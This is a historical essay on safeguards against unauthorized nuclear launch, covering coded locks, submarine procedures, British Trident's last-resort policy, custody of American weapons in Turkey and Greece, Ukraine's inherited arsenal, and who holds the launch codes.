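Blair was on duty in October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, when an order to raise the alert arrived shortly before midnight. He and his partner opened the safe, took out the keys and authentication codes, and strapped in, as he recalled in the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair*. Crews trained to fire within about sixty seconds of receiving a launch order. That night the two men had everything they needed to cast their launch vote except the order itself, though the crew in another centre would also have had to act.

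Blair wrote in 2015 that the new panels introduced "for the first time a technical obstacle" to an unauthorized launch. The widely spaced switches and the second vote were earlier technical obstacles, but they depended on other launch officers, who had the same training and, in a crisis, might have had the same fears. Rivet Save was the first measure to make all the crews depend on a code held by higher command.

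The veto also depends on equipment, because a crew must be able to reach the missiles to block a launch. Blair argued in TIME's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that an incident in Wyoming had compromised the safeguards against unauthorized launch "for the better part of an hour". He acknowledged that he was describing a remote, worst-case danger that the Pentagon considered implausible.

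Faults could create a danger even when everyone obeyed orders. In a 1962 checklist that Blair quotes, the Air Force warned crews about an alarm that meant about half the conditions for a launch had been met. Crews were to recalibrate the missile at once, which would hold off an accidental launch for about two hours and forty minutes. Blair adds that SAC's only further remedy was to park a truck on the silo lid, in the hope that it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open. He cites no document for the claim about the truck.

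### Crew discipline since 2013

Launch officers can still sleep underground, but the US Department of Defense says that at least one is always awake and monitoring the launch systems. Both must be awake if the centre's blast door is open. In April 2013 a crew at Minot in North Dakota deliberately left the door open while one of them slept, and a crew at Malmstrom in Montana did the same in May. The Air Force punished all four officers administratively, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*. An intruder who got past the guards above ground would have found the door open and only one officer awake, but no unlock code, which has not been kept in the room since Rivet Save.

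A larger scandal followed in 2014, when the Air Force, while investigating drug use by officers, discovered that 34 missileers had been cheating on their monthly certification exams. It eventually withdrew certification from 92, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. They belonged to the 341st Missile Wing at Malmstrom, which had 150 Minuteman III missiles, about a third of the land-based force. The Stimson Center's *What the Air Force can learn from the nuclear cheating scandal* notes that launch officers study the handling of missile codes and emergency war orders.

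Cheating on an exam is very different from conspiring to fire a missile, and the unlock code would restrain a dishonest officer as well as an honest one. But the two-person rule relies on officers to notice and report a colleague's wrongdoing, so it is troubling that dozens of them were breaking the rules and that the Air Force found out only through an unrelated drugs inquiry. Officers who cover for each other over exam answers might never do so over a launch, but that is hard to know in advance.

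The new secretary of the Air Force, Deborah Lee James, visited all three missile bases that January. The Arms Control Association reported that she criticized the burden of testing and suggested incentive pay and medals. Robert Goldich, a former defence specialist at the Congressional Research Service, doubted that incentives would fix much if the missile force couldn't convince its people that their work was important.

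Blair obtained a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Some were deliberate violations of safety rules. Others were mechanical failures, including those of handling equipment, so the total is a poor measure of how well the crews behaved.

### The codes today

According to Wiese, the codes for enabling and launching a Minuteman III now come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, which took over SAC's nuclear role. After enabling the missiles, the crew must turn a key and three cooperative launch switches at the same time, and a second crew must also vote to launch. Several centres acting together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch. This protects the president's order from a crew that refuses to carry it out, but a lone crew also could not veto a launch if enough of the others wanted one.

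The Air Force replaces the codes every year. Teams used to visit each silo to do this, which took up to twenty hours and required extra guards, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*. More recently, crews have sent the new codes and keys to the missiles from the launch centre, according to MilitarySpot's *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely*. Fewer people now have to open a silo, but the security of the new codes depends more on the encryption of the link that carries them.

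## Forces that did without weapon locks

A launch from one of the US Navy's ballistic missile submarines took much of the crew, whereas two officers ran a Minuteman launch centre. For years the Navy argued that the crew's involvement made a coded lock unnecessary. Until 1997, an American submarine on patrol carried everything it physically needed to fire its missiles, as British submarines still do.

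### Why the Navy kept locks off its missiles

The dangers that prompted Kennedy's 1962 order hardly existed at sea. No ally shared custody of a submarine's missiles, and a thief would have had to capture the vessel first. Locks could also have prevented a loyal crew from retaliating, because a submerged submarine is harder to reach than a silo and the code might never have arrived. Some of the Navy's nuclear depth charges had PALs, but it activated them only when the weapons came ashore.

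Submariners' main argument against PALs was the number of people needed for a launch. Mel Lyman, a retired captain who managed a weapons safety programme at the Applied Physics Laboratory, explained their case in an article for the Naval Submarine League. Two people in a launch centre or a cockpit might start a war by themselves, but a submarine launch was so complicated and needed so many people that a PAL seemed "unnecessarily redundant".

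The argument about communications is weak for an American submarine. By Lyman's account, a crew could fire only on an order radioed from the national command, so a code could have come with the order, as Wiesner had argued. A lock would disarm a loyal crew only if the crew was supposed to fire without an order. Some submariners denied that they were hard to command. Another article for the Naval Submarine League, written soon after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1987 INF missile treaty, complained of "myths" about submarine command and control.

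### What a launch required

A launch began with an emergency action message, which the crew decoded to learn which forces were to attack, which targets, and when. As in a Minuteman centre, the crew checked an authentication value in the message against a sealed one on board. If everything agreed, the captain announced over the ship's loudspeakers that the release of nuclear weapons had been directed. The executive officer, his second in command, made a similar announcement over a separate telephone circuit, and the missile technicians had to hear both before they could comply. Drills used different wording, so the crew never heard in practice that nuclear weapons had been released.

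The captain had his own key, and the weapons officer had the trigger. PBS NewsHour reporters who watched a drill aboard the USS *Pennsylvania* described the trigger as a black device like a joystick.

Many people therefore had to cooperate, but far fewer had to judge independently whether the order was real. In Lyman's account, the captain's team checked the message, and the technicians relied on the two announcements. If the captain, the executive officer and the people who decoded the message had conspired, or had all made the same mistake, the technicians would have heard the same announcements as in a real war. Even that small conspiracy would have been difficult to assemble, though, and anyone else on board might have become suspicious and refused.

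### A safe for the captain's key

In February 1990 Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, called for American and Soviet "fail-safe" reviews of the safeguards against accidental and unauthorized launches. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet 'Fail-Safe Review' to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990) reported that the Navy considered more restrictions unnecessary and thought they would weaken deterrence. Barry Blechman, the director of the Stimson Center, called the absence of PALs on naval weapons "an outrage". A newer worry was that the Navy was putting nuclear cruise missiles on many smaller ships, where more sailors could get at them. The argument that the complexity of a ballistic missile launch guarded against unauthorized use did not obviously apply to these weapons.

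Secretary of Defense Richard Cheney set up an advisory committee led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The committee reported in 1992, and much of its report is still classified. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee's technology group considered coded electronic locks for every nuclear weapon system at sea. The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch. Nunn wanted these devices, but the Air Force and Navy opposed them because an enemy might learn to trigger them. There is little public evidence that the idea led to any action.

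For the missile submarines, the committee recommended locking a critical component in a safe that the crew could not open until it received the combination from outside. Cheney ordered the Navy to comply, and President Bill Clinton later made this a presidential directive. The Navy installed the safes in the summer of 1997 and put the system fully into effect on 1 October.

The component was the captain's key. Lyman describes how the safe works in outline:

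- The door has two combination locks with the same combination, and either one opens it, so a single broken lock cannot prevent a launch.
- A team on shore sets the combination. Half the team knows one half of the number and the other half knows the rest.
- The crew works out the combination from a value in the launch order, while other launch preparations continue.

The Navy had insisted that the system not delay a launch or change the order's length or format. The system could meet both conditions because the order apparently already carried a PAL value for other forces. This answers the old objection about communications quite well.

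Lyman called the safe "use control" rather than a PAL because it locks up one part of the launch system, not the individual missiles and warheads. He also denied that it was there to stop a rogue crew, writing that the committee had examined that argument and found it "fallacious". He gave two other reasons for the safe. With the Cold War over, the force could be slightly less ready to fire. The captain would also have a second confirmation that the order was real, because separate organizations created the authentication value and the combination and sent them by separate routes.

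The second reason does not explain the safe very well, because another sealed authenticator would have given the captain the same reassurance without taking away his key. Whatever the committee thought of rogue crews, it chose a device that restrains the crew, and its mandate included assurance against unauthorized use.

A whole crew with tools and weeks at sea could presumably force the safe open or find a way around the missing key. The safe is a better obstacle to a captain and a few confederates, who would have to break into it without alarming the rest of the crew.

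### Bombers with two locks

Kennedy's order also left out most of the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC). They had coded switches by about 1977, around the time SAC changed its Minuteman panels.

A bomber's base may come under attack within minutes, so the crew may have to take off before the president has made a decision and wait in the air for an order to attack or return. The B-1's two coded controls suited this situation. Ground staff unlocked the weapons' PALs before take-off, but the aircraft's own lock, which the Department of Defense calls the Code Enable System, still kept the crew from preparing and releasing the bombs. The crew would receive the code for that lock only if the president ordered an attack.

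The B-1's cockpit also has switches for nuclear consent, unlocking and prearming. Ground crews leave them in their safe positions, close guards over the last two, and wire and seal all three. The seals let an inspector see afterward that somebody has moved a switch, but the coded lock is what would stop the crew from using the weapons.

This arrangement controls the aircrew but gives up some protection against theft. Anyone who removed a bomb from a B-1 after a forced landing would leave the aircraft's lock behind and have a bomb whose PAL was already open. Planners may have thought this acceptable because a bomb spends only hours on an alert flight, compared with years in storage.

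Procedure alone was never likely to be enough for aircraft, because their crews are small and a single-seat fighter has nobody aboard to watch the pilot. US Air Force rules allow exceptions to the two-person rule and list flying on alert as an example.

### The British bomb and its key

Britain relied on procedure even for bombs. In November 2007 the BBC's *Newsnight* reported that the Royal Air Force had armed its nuclear bombs by turning a bicycle lock key, with no other security on the bomb itself. The basic fact does not seem to be in dispute. The World Socialist Web Site (2007), a political outlet hostile to British nuclear weapons, repeated the programme's findings. The UK Defence Journal, in an article defending the weapons' independence, describes the key in much the same way and writes that the government revealed in 2007 that its weapons had no PALs.

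A key of this kind could prevent idle tampering, but it could not replace a code because headquarters could not transmit a key to an aircraft in flight. Someone had to give the crew the key before take-off, and after that they needed nothing more.

The RAF relied on people to control access to its WE177 bomb. An anonymous contributor to *WE177*, a forum thread begun by Treble One, describes a "No Lone Zone" around the bomb, where nobody could be alone with it, and a formal transfer of custody from the store to the officer supervising the loading and then to the aircrew. These details are plausible, though an anonymous post is weak evidence. The same contributor argues that the WE177 needed no "dual key" because it belonged entirely to Britain. That is reasonable, since a dual key divides control between two governments and only one was involved here. But British ownership did nothing to prevent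 a British crew from acting without orders.

The RAF withdrew its last nuclear bomb in 1998, according to the British journal and the account of the BBC programme. Rear Admiral John Gower, formerly the Ministry of Defence's senior policy officer for nuclear command and control, dates the end of Britain's shorter-range weapons to 1994. Since then Britain has had only Trident missiles on submarines.

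### Trident and the last resort

In March 1995 Lord Kennet asked whether British Trident missiles would have coded devices or PALs "like all United States nuclear weapons systems". The government replied that it did not comment in detail on command and control (Hansard 1995). Kennet was mistaken about the Americans, whose missile submarines had no such device until two years later. When the US Navy added one, it could not alter any equipment it shared with Britain, which had bought the same missile system. It chose a safe for the captain's key, which required no change to the British boats.

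Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, explains the British choice most fully. The system has no PALs, "either physical or electronic", because of the "last resort" policy. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commanding officer of every missile submarine, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The commander may open the letter only after a long process of establishing that such an attack has probably happened. If it tells him to fire, he must be able to do so even if nobody is left in Britain to send a code.

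This argument is much stronger than the American one about communications. An American crew needed an order from outside, while a British crew may have to act on one already in its own safe. Putting a code in the safe with the letter would not help much, since whoever broke in to read the letter would find the code too. Spare copies of the codes on land would be less safe than in the United States because, according to Gower, Britain is a relatively small nation that an overwhelming strike could devastate.

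British launch procedure is strict in normal circumstances. Only the prime minister can order a launch, although he or she may name deputies in a crisis. Two operators handle the message at every stage on its way to the submarine. On board, two officers other than the commanding officer authenticate it and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. The missiles have had no targets set since 1994 and are normally at several days' notice to fire.

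All of this makes it very hard to forge an order from the prime minister, but it does less to stop a crew from firing without one. The notice to fire describes the submarine's readiness, which a crew can raise without help. Gower says every submarine practises very high readiness for part of its patrol. The UK Defence Journal states that a commander with the support of his crew can launch without being sent a code.

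In February 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard told the Commons that "only the Prime Minister can authorise the firing" of British nuclear weapons, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Deterrent* (2026). That is a statement about authority, and it is compatible with a crew being physically able to fire without it. (Britain is also buying nuclear-capable F-35 aircraft, as Chatham House (2025) noted. If they ever carried American bombs, American custodians and codes would presumably come with them.)

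### Can civilians rely on trust?

The case for trusting the crews is a serious one. Navies choose missile submarine officers carefully, train them for years and watch them closely. A commander who wanted to start a war would need help from colleagues who had passed the same selection and had families at home. Lyman wrote that every missile submarine captain he had met was fully aware of the rules for using nuclear weapons. A lock, however, can fail, or the crew may lack the code, when the country needs the weapon.

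But Lyman could form that opinion because he had served with those captains. A prime minister or a member of Congress has not, and must rely on one naval officer's opinion of another. Ministers can ask for screening records and exercise results, but these show how officers behave when they know the order is a drill. They are weak evidence of how a crew would behave if it had heard nothing from home for days and believed there had been a war. No American or British submarine is known to have fired a missile without orders, which is reassuring about peacetime, but a crew's behavior in that situation remains untested.

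The submarine's secrecy makes the problem worse. Gower explains that a missile submarine on patrol does not transmit, and that no system requiring it to reply would be acceptable. Nobody ashore can therefore check on the crew without giving up the concealment that protects the submarine. British civilians outside government could not find out how much they were relying on trust, because Kennet's 1995 question went unanswered.

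Civilians who rely on locks still have to trust the engineers who say that a lock works and the officers who say that it is switched on. McNamara seems to have been badly misled about the Minuteman panels. The difference is that someone can test a lock by entering the wrong code. The Kirkpatrick committee recommended both coded devices and better standards of personnel reliability.

Gower also observes that Britain, unlike every other nuclear state, gives its armed forces no formal role in deciding whether to launch. Yet a British submarine's officers have everything they need to carry out a launch. In the usual terms, British control is formally assertive but delegative aboard the submarine.

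### Where procedure can take the place of a lock

| Force | Who takes part in firing | What must come from outside before the weapon will work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American missile submarine before October 1997 | The captain's team and the missile technicians | Nothing |
| American missile submarine since then | The same people | The value that gives the combination of the safe |
| American bomber with a coded switch | A small aircrew | The code for the aircraft's lock |
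| RAF aircraft with a WE177 bomb | A small aircrew | Nothing, once someone has handed over the key |
| British Trident submarine | The commander, his officers and crew | Nothing |

A large crew is the best substitute for a lock, provided that its members can judge the order for themselves. Ten people are a serious obstacle to an unauthorized launch if each of them sees the message and can stop the launch, but much less of one if they act on the captain's word. By this standard, the submarines did fairly well. The RAF's bombers did poorly because they had very few people aboard to object.

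Thieves and foreign troops cannot easily reach a submarine at sea, but its isolation also makes misuse by the crew harder to stop, because a superior officer who suspects that something is wrong cannot easily reach it either. Everybody on board also depends on the same few messages, so the whole crew could come to share a mistaken belief about what is happening at home.

Poor communications justify leaving out a lock only if the government wants the crew to be able to fire after losing contact. Britain wants this and accepts the risk of an unauthorized launch in return. The United States did not, so the Navy had few arguments left against a code once American engineers had worked out how to use a value in the existing order.

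Procedures also work much better against some threats than others. They can stop one disturbed sailor, because his shipmates will not help him. On NATO airfields in 1960, the dangers were that people would capture a weapon or that a government would tell its own unit to disobey the rules. Procedures do nothing to stop captors who ignore them, and little to stop a unit acting on its government's orders.

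## Contested custody in Turkey, Greece and Ukraine

American officials had worried about captors of this kind in Turkey since May 1960, when army officers overthrew the government. The first American nuclear weapons had arrived there only the year before. Staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later told the State Department that the leaders of such a coup "might seize control of one or more of the inadequately protected weapons", and that Norstad had twice almost ordered all the weapons out of the country. The National Security Archive (2019) published this conversation and Norstad's reply. Norstad said that officers had only carried out a routine review of the standing evacuation plans, and that he had not known about it at the time. Reviewing those plans during a coup suggests some anxiety, but much less than twice almost ordering the weapons out would.

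The Jupiter missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union, made the problem much more serious. In 1959 Henry Owen of the State Department warned that the United States could not easily take them back if "an irresponsible Turkish government came to power". He thought Turkey could start a general war by firing them "in haste or error". In 1961 Under Secretary of State Chester Bowles asked McNamara to ensure that the Turks could not use the missiles without American cooperation. McNamara replied that the Pentagon was introducing "the best feasible methods of control". He probably meant a two-key system, in which an American and a Turkish officer each had to turn a key.

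### The Jupiters in October 1962

On 22 October 1962, a few hours before Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, Secretary of State Rusk asked whether the missiles in Turkey were operational, and he seems to have assumed they were not. Gilpatric told him that fifteen were on alert, according to *61 Years Ago Today*, a post on the Antiwar.com blog. The missiles still had no PALs, although Kennedy had given them first priority that spring.

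Kennedy feared that the Soviet Union would respond to an American attack on Cuba by striking the Jupiter sites, and that the crews would think a general war had begun and fire. He told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have the Joint Chiefs send the sites new orders. According to History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out*, when Kennedy asked about this two days later, on the 22nd, Nitze said that the Chiefs considered their existing instructions sufficient and objected to a new order because it "compromises their standing instructions". He added that, in their view, a Soviet nuclear attack required immediate execution of the European Defense Plan, "which is nuclear war". When Kennedy pressed him on this, Nitze assured him that nothing could be fired without a presidential order.

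These two assurances are hard to reconcile. Kennedy could not know whether a crew under attack would remember the plan for immediate execution or the rule about waiting for the president. He told Nitze that they should not "accept the Chiefs' word on that one" and insisted on a new message.

There are two versions of Kennedy's order. *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 22* (State Department, Office of the Historian) records McNamara telling the Chiefs that nobody was to release the warheads in Turkey and Italy during an attack on the missiles, and that the Americans should destroy the warheads if "our angry allies" seemed about to take them. General Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent the NATO commander a message that prohibited firing without the president's specific authorization. In an attack, the American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons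 if any attempt is made to fire them".

Taylor's message is better evidence of what the custodians were supposed to do than McNamara's remarks, even though History News Network omits a few words in quoting it. McNamara was giving the gist, and the surviving notes of his remarks were made from transcripts in 1976. In both versions, the custodians were to destroy the weapons rather than allow an unauthorized launch. But in McNamara's version they were to act when an ally was about to take the warheads, and in Taylor's when somebody tried to fire them. If Turkish troops had occupied a site without touching the controls, the American there would have had to destroy the warhead under McNamara's version but could have waited under Taylor's.

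Control of the warhead depended on the American who held the launch key. He might have had to act within minutes, under bombardment, against Turkish soldiers he worked with every day. They could not launch in the normal way without his key, but they could have taken it from him. A coded lock would have kept the warhead from arming even if he had been killed or had failed to act, provided that the code was kept somewhere else.

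The custodians never had to carry out the order. Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he would remove the Jupiters, and the Air Force dismantled them in April 1963 in operations called Pot Pie I and Pot Pie II (National Security Archive, 2023). McNamara told Turkey's defence minister that Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would do the job better. But American bombs and short-range missiles stayed in Turkey, and howitzer shells arrived in 1965.

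### Greece and Turkey in 1974

Greece's military junta organized a coup in Cyprus in July 1974, and Turkey invaded the island on 20 July. The two countries, both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil, were close to war.

Thomas Reed worked on command and control at the Pentagon and later became secretary of the Air Force. In his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004), he wrote that when fighting broke out between two allies in 1974, the secretary of defense discovered that many tactical nuclear weapons had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted those weapons. Kennedy had ordered locks for all these weapons twelve years earlier. Reed did not name the countries, but Greece and Turkey are the only pair that fits.

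Official records support part of this. The Pentagon's own history of the crisis, the OSD Historical Office's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, reports that when the Turks landed, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger gave the US European Command an order about aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. Censors have deleted the description of what the command had to do. The order was very probably to take the nuclear weapons off the aircraft and missiles, because the surviving text mentions something coming "from" the missiles, and aircraft and air defence missiles were the weapons on which allied forces kept American warheads ready. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told the British foreign secretary that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured". This could mean that American troops had locked them in bunkers, flown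 them out or put more guards around them.

The OSD Historical Office also mentions reports that the Turks were "not cooperating fully with U.S. efforts". At a meeting on 21 July, Schlesinger and Kissinger discussed a proposal that censors have almost entirely redacted. Schlesinger thought the Soviet Union would have to be told but would not object, since "they would regard this as quite a plum". Withdrawing the nuclear weapons from the region would fit that description, but so would other American concessions.

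Schlesinger had reason to doubt that either government was in full control of its forces. The Turkish prime minister had promised that his troops would not fire unless fired on, but the Turks bombed two Cypriot towns. Schlesinger suggested to Kissinger that the Turkish military had "their own ideas" about what to do once fighting started. In Greece, the junta called up its forces on 20 July, which put officers who were not loyal to it in command of combat units. By the early hours of 24 July the junta had fallen and a civilian was prime minister, so the American custodians in Greece had a new host government.

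There is good evidence that Washington feared for the weapons and moved quickly to protect them. Reed's claim about the local commanders is less certain. He was well placed to hear such things, but he wrote thirty years later, and the released records neither confirm nor contradict him. His claim that locks were missing is easier to believe, since installation had already fallen behind the 1962 schedule and the number of weapons had kept growing. In the late 1960s McNamara spoke of 7,000 weapons in NATO Europe.

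The armed forces reportedly took another two years, until about 1976, to finish installing the locks. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had the older mechanical locks.

### "A couple of Turks wandered into these areas"

Congress cut off military aid to Turkey in February 1975 because Turkey had used American equipment in the invasion. Turkey responded by closing American installations, except the air bases at Incirlik and Izmir, which had NATO missions. On 9 August President Gerald Ford discussed the nuclear weapons with Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The reason for the discussion is still secret.

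Brown reported that the Turks had behaved responsibly so far, but that during the takeover of the American facilities "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably the storage sites. If the American officer in charge of a site could not communicate with the outside, he had "the discretion to start shooting". Brown wanted to remove that discretion except in "an obvious raid". To avoid a "nasty incident", Schlesinger planned to tell the Turkish government that there had been some "mistake" and then take the weapons out, according to the National Security Archive.

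Brown was surely right that an officer should not start a battle with an ally over two soldiers who had lost their way. But holding fire is risky if the bombs behind him have no locks, because he may not get a second chance to stop an intruder. Locks give him time to find out what the intruders want. If installation continued until 1976, some of the weapons in Turkey may still have had none when Brown made his suggestion.

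### Ukraine's inherited weapons, 1991–1996

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, for some 176 intercontinental missiles and a few dozen heavy bombers. There were also several thousand shorter-range weapons, which were the easiest to carry off. Soviet and then Russian forces moved these to Russia by May 1992. The remaining strategic weapons were the world's third largest nuclear arsenal by number of warheads.

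But Ukraine could not fire the missiles, because Moscow kept the codes and the command system that sent launch orders. Ukrainian soldiers guarded the bases, and in 1992 many of the officers who ran the missiles swore loyalty to the new state. Feaver and Geers see the purpose of a PAL as separating "possession from usability", and here that separation was between two countries that increasingly distrusted each other.

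An agreement signed in Minsk on 30 December 1991 gave Ukraine a veto on paper. The Russian president could decide to use the weapons only with the agreement of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the other republics where strategic weapons remained. The veto was weak because it worked only if he asked them first. Ukraine was better protected by having its own people at the bases, where they might have interfered with a launch. As Ukraine's control of the bases grew, Russia could not be certain of being able to use the missiles there.

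Specialists disagreed about how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control of the weapons. A commonly quoted estimate was twelve to eighteen months. Ukraine had advantages that a terrorist or a rebellious battalion would not have, including undisturbed possession and a large missile industry that had designed and built some of the missiles. Any estimate was uncertain because few people outside Russia knew how well the Soviet controls would withstand a state with these resources.

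Even with control of the arsenal, Ukraine would have had no plant for making or renewing warheads, which need regular maintenance. The missiles had been designed to hit the United States, not a neighbour, and Ukraine's economy was collapsing. An arsenal that worked after eighteen months might not have worked ten years later, so the codes were perhaps not the largest obstacle to a lasting Ukrainian deterrent.

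The weapons were still valuable in negotiations. In 1993 the Ukrainian parliament claimed ownership of them, and the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent against Russia. Steven Miller of Harvard replied that trying to do so would make Ukraine less secure. Moscow and Washington both wanted the weapons gone, but neither could take them by force without unacceptable consequences. Because of the locks, Ukraine could not threaten to fire the missiles, which gave the other governments time to negotiate. But they could not simply wait, since a year or two of determined work might have enabled Ukraine to launch them.

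In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia. In return, Ukraine would receive fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money for dismantling the missiles, and security assurances. Russia, the United States and Britain signed those assurances in Budapest that December, promising among other things to respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996.

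Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine had given up weapons it could not then fire, along with a fair chance of being able to fire some of them later. Gaining that ability would have taken a dangerous year or more, during which Russia would have had strong reasons to stop Ukraine and the West little reason to help. Many Ukrainians now believe that their country gave away its protection, and others reply that it never had a usable deterrent, but both views are exaggerated.

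### Incirlik in July 2016

Outside experts believed that about fifty American B61 bombs were stored at Incirlik air base in Turkey when part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan on the night of 15 July 2016. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled the plotters' fighters, and when the coup failed the police arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van. Turkey temporarily closed the airspace around the base and cut off its outside electricity for about a week, so the Americans there relied on generators.

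This came close to what the Joint Committee's staff had imagined in 1960. But there is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs, which were much harder to reach than those on the runways of 1960. American bombs in Europe are now kept in vaults in the floors of hardened aircraft shelters. Each vault holds up to four bombs and is monitored by cameras and motion detectors. NATO approved this system in 1988 and was using it widely by 1995. Crews no longer have to choose between leaving bombs on parked aircraft and spending hours fetching them from a distant bunker.

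An intruder in 2016 would have had to get past the American guards, open the vault, and then defeat the lock in the bomb. An ordinary group of mutineers would probably have run out of time. A host government would have had far more time, and it could also have made it hard for the Americans to act in that time. If the Americans had wanted to fly the bombs out that weekend, they would have needed to use airspace that Turkey had closed.

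The question of custody came up again in October 2019, when the United States and Turkey quarrelled over Syria. According to the National Security Archive, fifty American nuclear weapons were still at Incirlik. Erdoğan had recently complained that other countries had nuclear weapons and Turkey did not, saying "This I cannot accept".

### NATO's shared weapons today

The arrangement that Dulles offered in 1957 survives on a much smaller scale. Recent outside estimates put about 100 American B61 bombs at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The governments do not confirm the numbers. Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian pilots train to deliver the bombs, but it is less clear whether Turkish pilots still do. The newer B61-12 has been replacing older versions of the bomb. In 2025 independent researchers found signs that American bombs had returned to Lakenheath,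 a base in England that American forces use.

In peacetime, an allied pilot has an aircraft and training but no bomb or code. The allies also have limited influence over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American legal survey *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* says the president has promised to consult them before using the weapons in the NATO area, but only in some situations, depending partly on whether there is time. *NATO Nuclear Use Decision-Making During the Cold War* says NATO deliberately left the procedure vague in that period because a precise one might have given the non-nuclear members a veto and made its nuclear threat less credible.

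The rules are similarly vague about what would happen if an ally seized a bomb. An allied government can refuse to let its pilots fly a nuclear mission. It has no right to keep the bomb, but it could use its troops around the base to seize it.

### Who has to act while the lock holds

A lock delays the use of a stolen weapon but does not recover it. The delay is useful only if it lasts longer than someone needs to notice the loss, decide what to do and reach the weapon.

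On 18 July 1974, during the Cyprus crisis, Kissinger asked General Brown how soon American troops could get to the island. Brown estimated 12 hours for the first forces from the United States and 18 hours for one or two battalions to land. Moving an entire battalion from elsewhere in Europe would have taken 60 hours. The simple lock that Sandia prepared for the Jupiters would have held up a skilled intruder for two to four hours. The slow replacement of the mechanical locks mattered because Greek or Turkish technicians who seized a weapon with a lock of that quality could have opened it long before any of these troops arrived. A site on the mainland might have been easier to reach than Cyprus, but hardly that much easier.

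During those first hours, the guards have to act, whether by resisting, calling for help or disabling the weapon. They need to know beforehand which of these they may do without asking permission. Kennedy had to decide this for the Jupiter custodians on the afternoon of a crisis, and thirteen years later Brown was still trying to do so for the sites in Turkey.

If the lock holds for days or months, political leaders have to decide what to do about the weapon, and they may find that decision very unwelcome. In Ukraine, they had years and used them to negotiate. In a coup like the one attempted in Turkey in 2016, a US president might have to choose within a day or two between sending troops against a NATO ally and asking for the bomb back from a government that might fall within days.

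## Who holds the codes, and the president's own order

Ukraine could not fire the missiles on its soil because Moscow kept the codes. In the United States, the armed forces keep the codes, though people often assume the president does. Kennedy's order let officials place the codes at any level of command, and military planners had a strong reason to want them in several places at once.

### The card in the president's pocket

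The "nuclear codes" that a president carries are on a plastic card, nicknamed the biscuit, and they prove who he is. To order an attack, he speaks to the officer in charge of the Pentagon's war room, who challenges him with letters from the phonetic alphabet. The president reads the reply from his card. As Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, explains, the war room then writes the launch order, adds the codes that the crews need and sends it directly to them. Three kinds of code are involved:

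| Code | What it does | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The codes on the president's card | Show the war room that the caller is the president | The president and the war room |
| Sealed authentication codes | Show the crews that the order is genuine | Military command posts, with matching codes in the crews' safes |
| Enabling codes | Unlock the weapon or the launcher | Military command posts, which send them with the order |

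According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months, and Ronald Reagan's ended up in a hospital rubbish bin after he was shot in 1981. A stranger who found the card could not unlock a bomb with it, and to give an order he would still have to reach the war room and pass for the president. The more likely harm is that a president without his card might lose time proving who he was.

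In March 1976, at hearings published as the House Committee on International Relations' *First use of nuclear weapons* (1976), Admiral Gerald Miller was asked how subordinates could tell a president's order from an impostor's. He said that a coded authentication accompanied the order down the chain, "actually almost to the weapon itself", and that in some cases the technique existed right at the weapon. He may have meant PALs.

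### Why the military kept the numbers

If only the president could supply the enabling codes, an enemy could disarm the whole force by killing him, a danger planners took seriously. Blair estimates that a few dozen well-aimed warheads could have wrecked the American command system during the Cold War, and missiles from submarines near the coast might have reached Washington before anyone had briefed the president.

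The armed forces therefore kept the codes at several headquarters. One was Looking Glass, a command aircraft with a general on board, which SAC kept in the air around the clock. Don Cotter, the Sandia engineer whom Agnew had asked about a lock, wrote in 1987 that spreading the codes too widely could weaken control, but keeping them in too few places might leave nobody alive to send them. He added that planners gave the survival of the force high priority.

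Each additional headquarters made the force harder to disarm, but it created another group of officers who could send a working launch order. Blair writes that the military had all the codes needed for a valid launch order, and that a crew like his could not have known whether the president had approved it. The new Minuteman panels of 1977 did not make higher command depend on the president.

A rebellious headquarters would still have faced procedural obstacles, presumably including the two-person rule, but the Navy relied on the same kind of safeguard before 1997. In technical terms, the president's control over the enabling codes depended on trust in the people who kept them.

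### Authority in advance

Some of those people also had the president's permission to act without him, a practice called predelegation. The public knew little about it until the government began releasing the documents in the 1990s.

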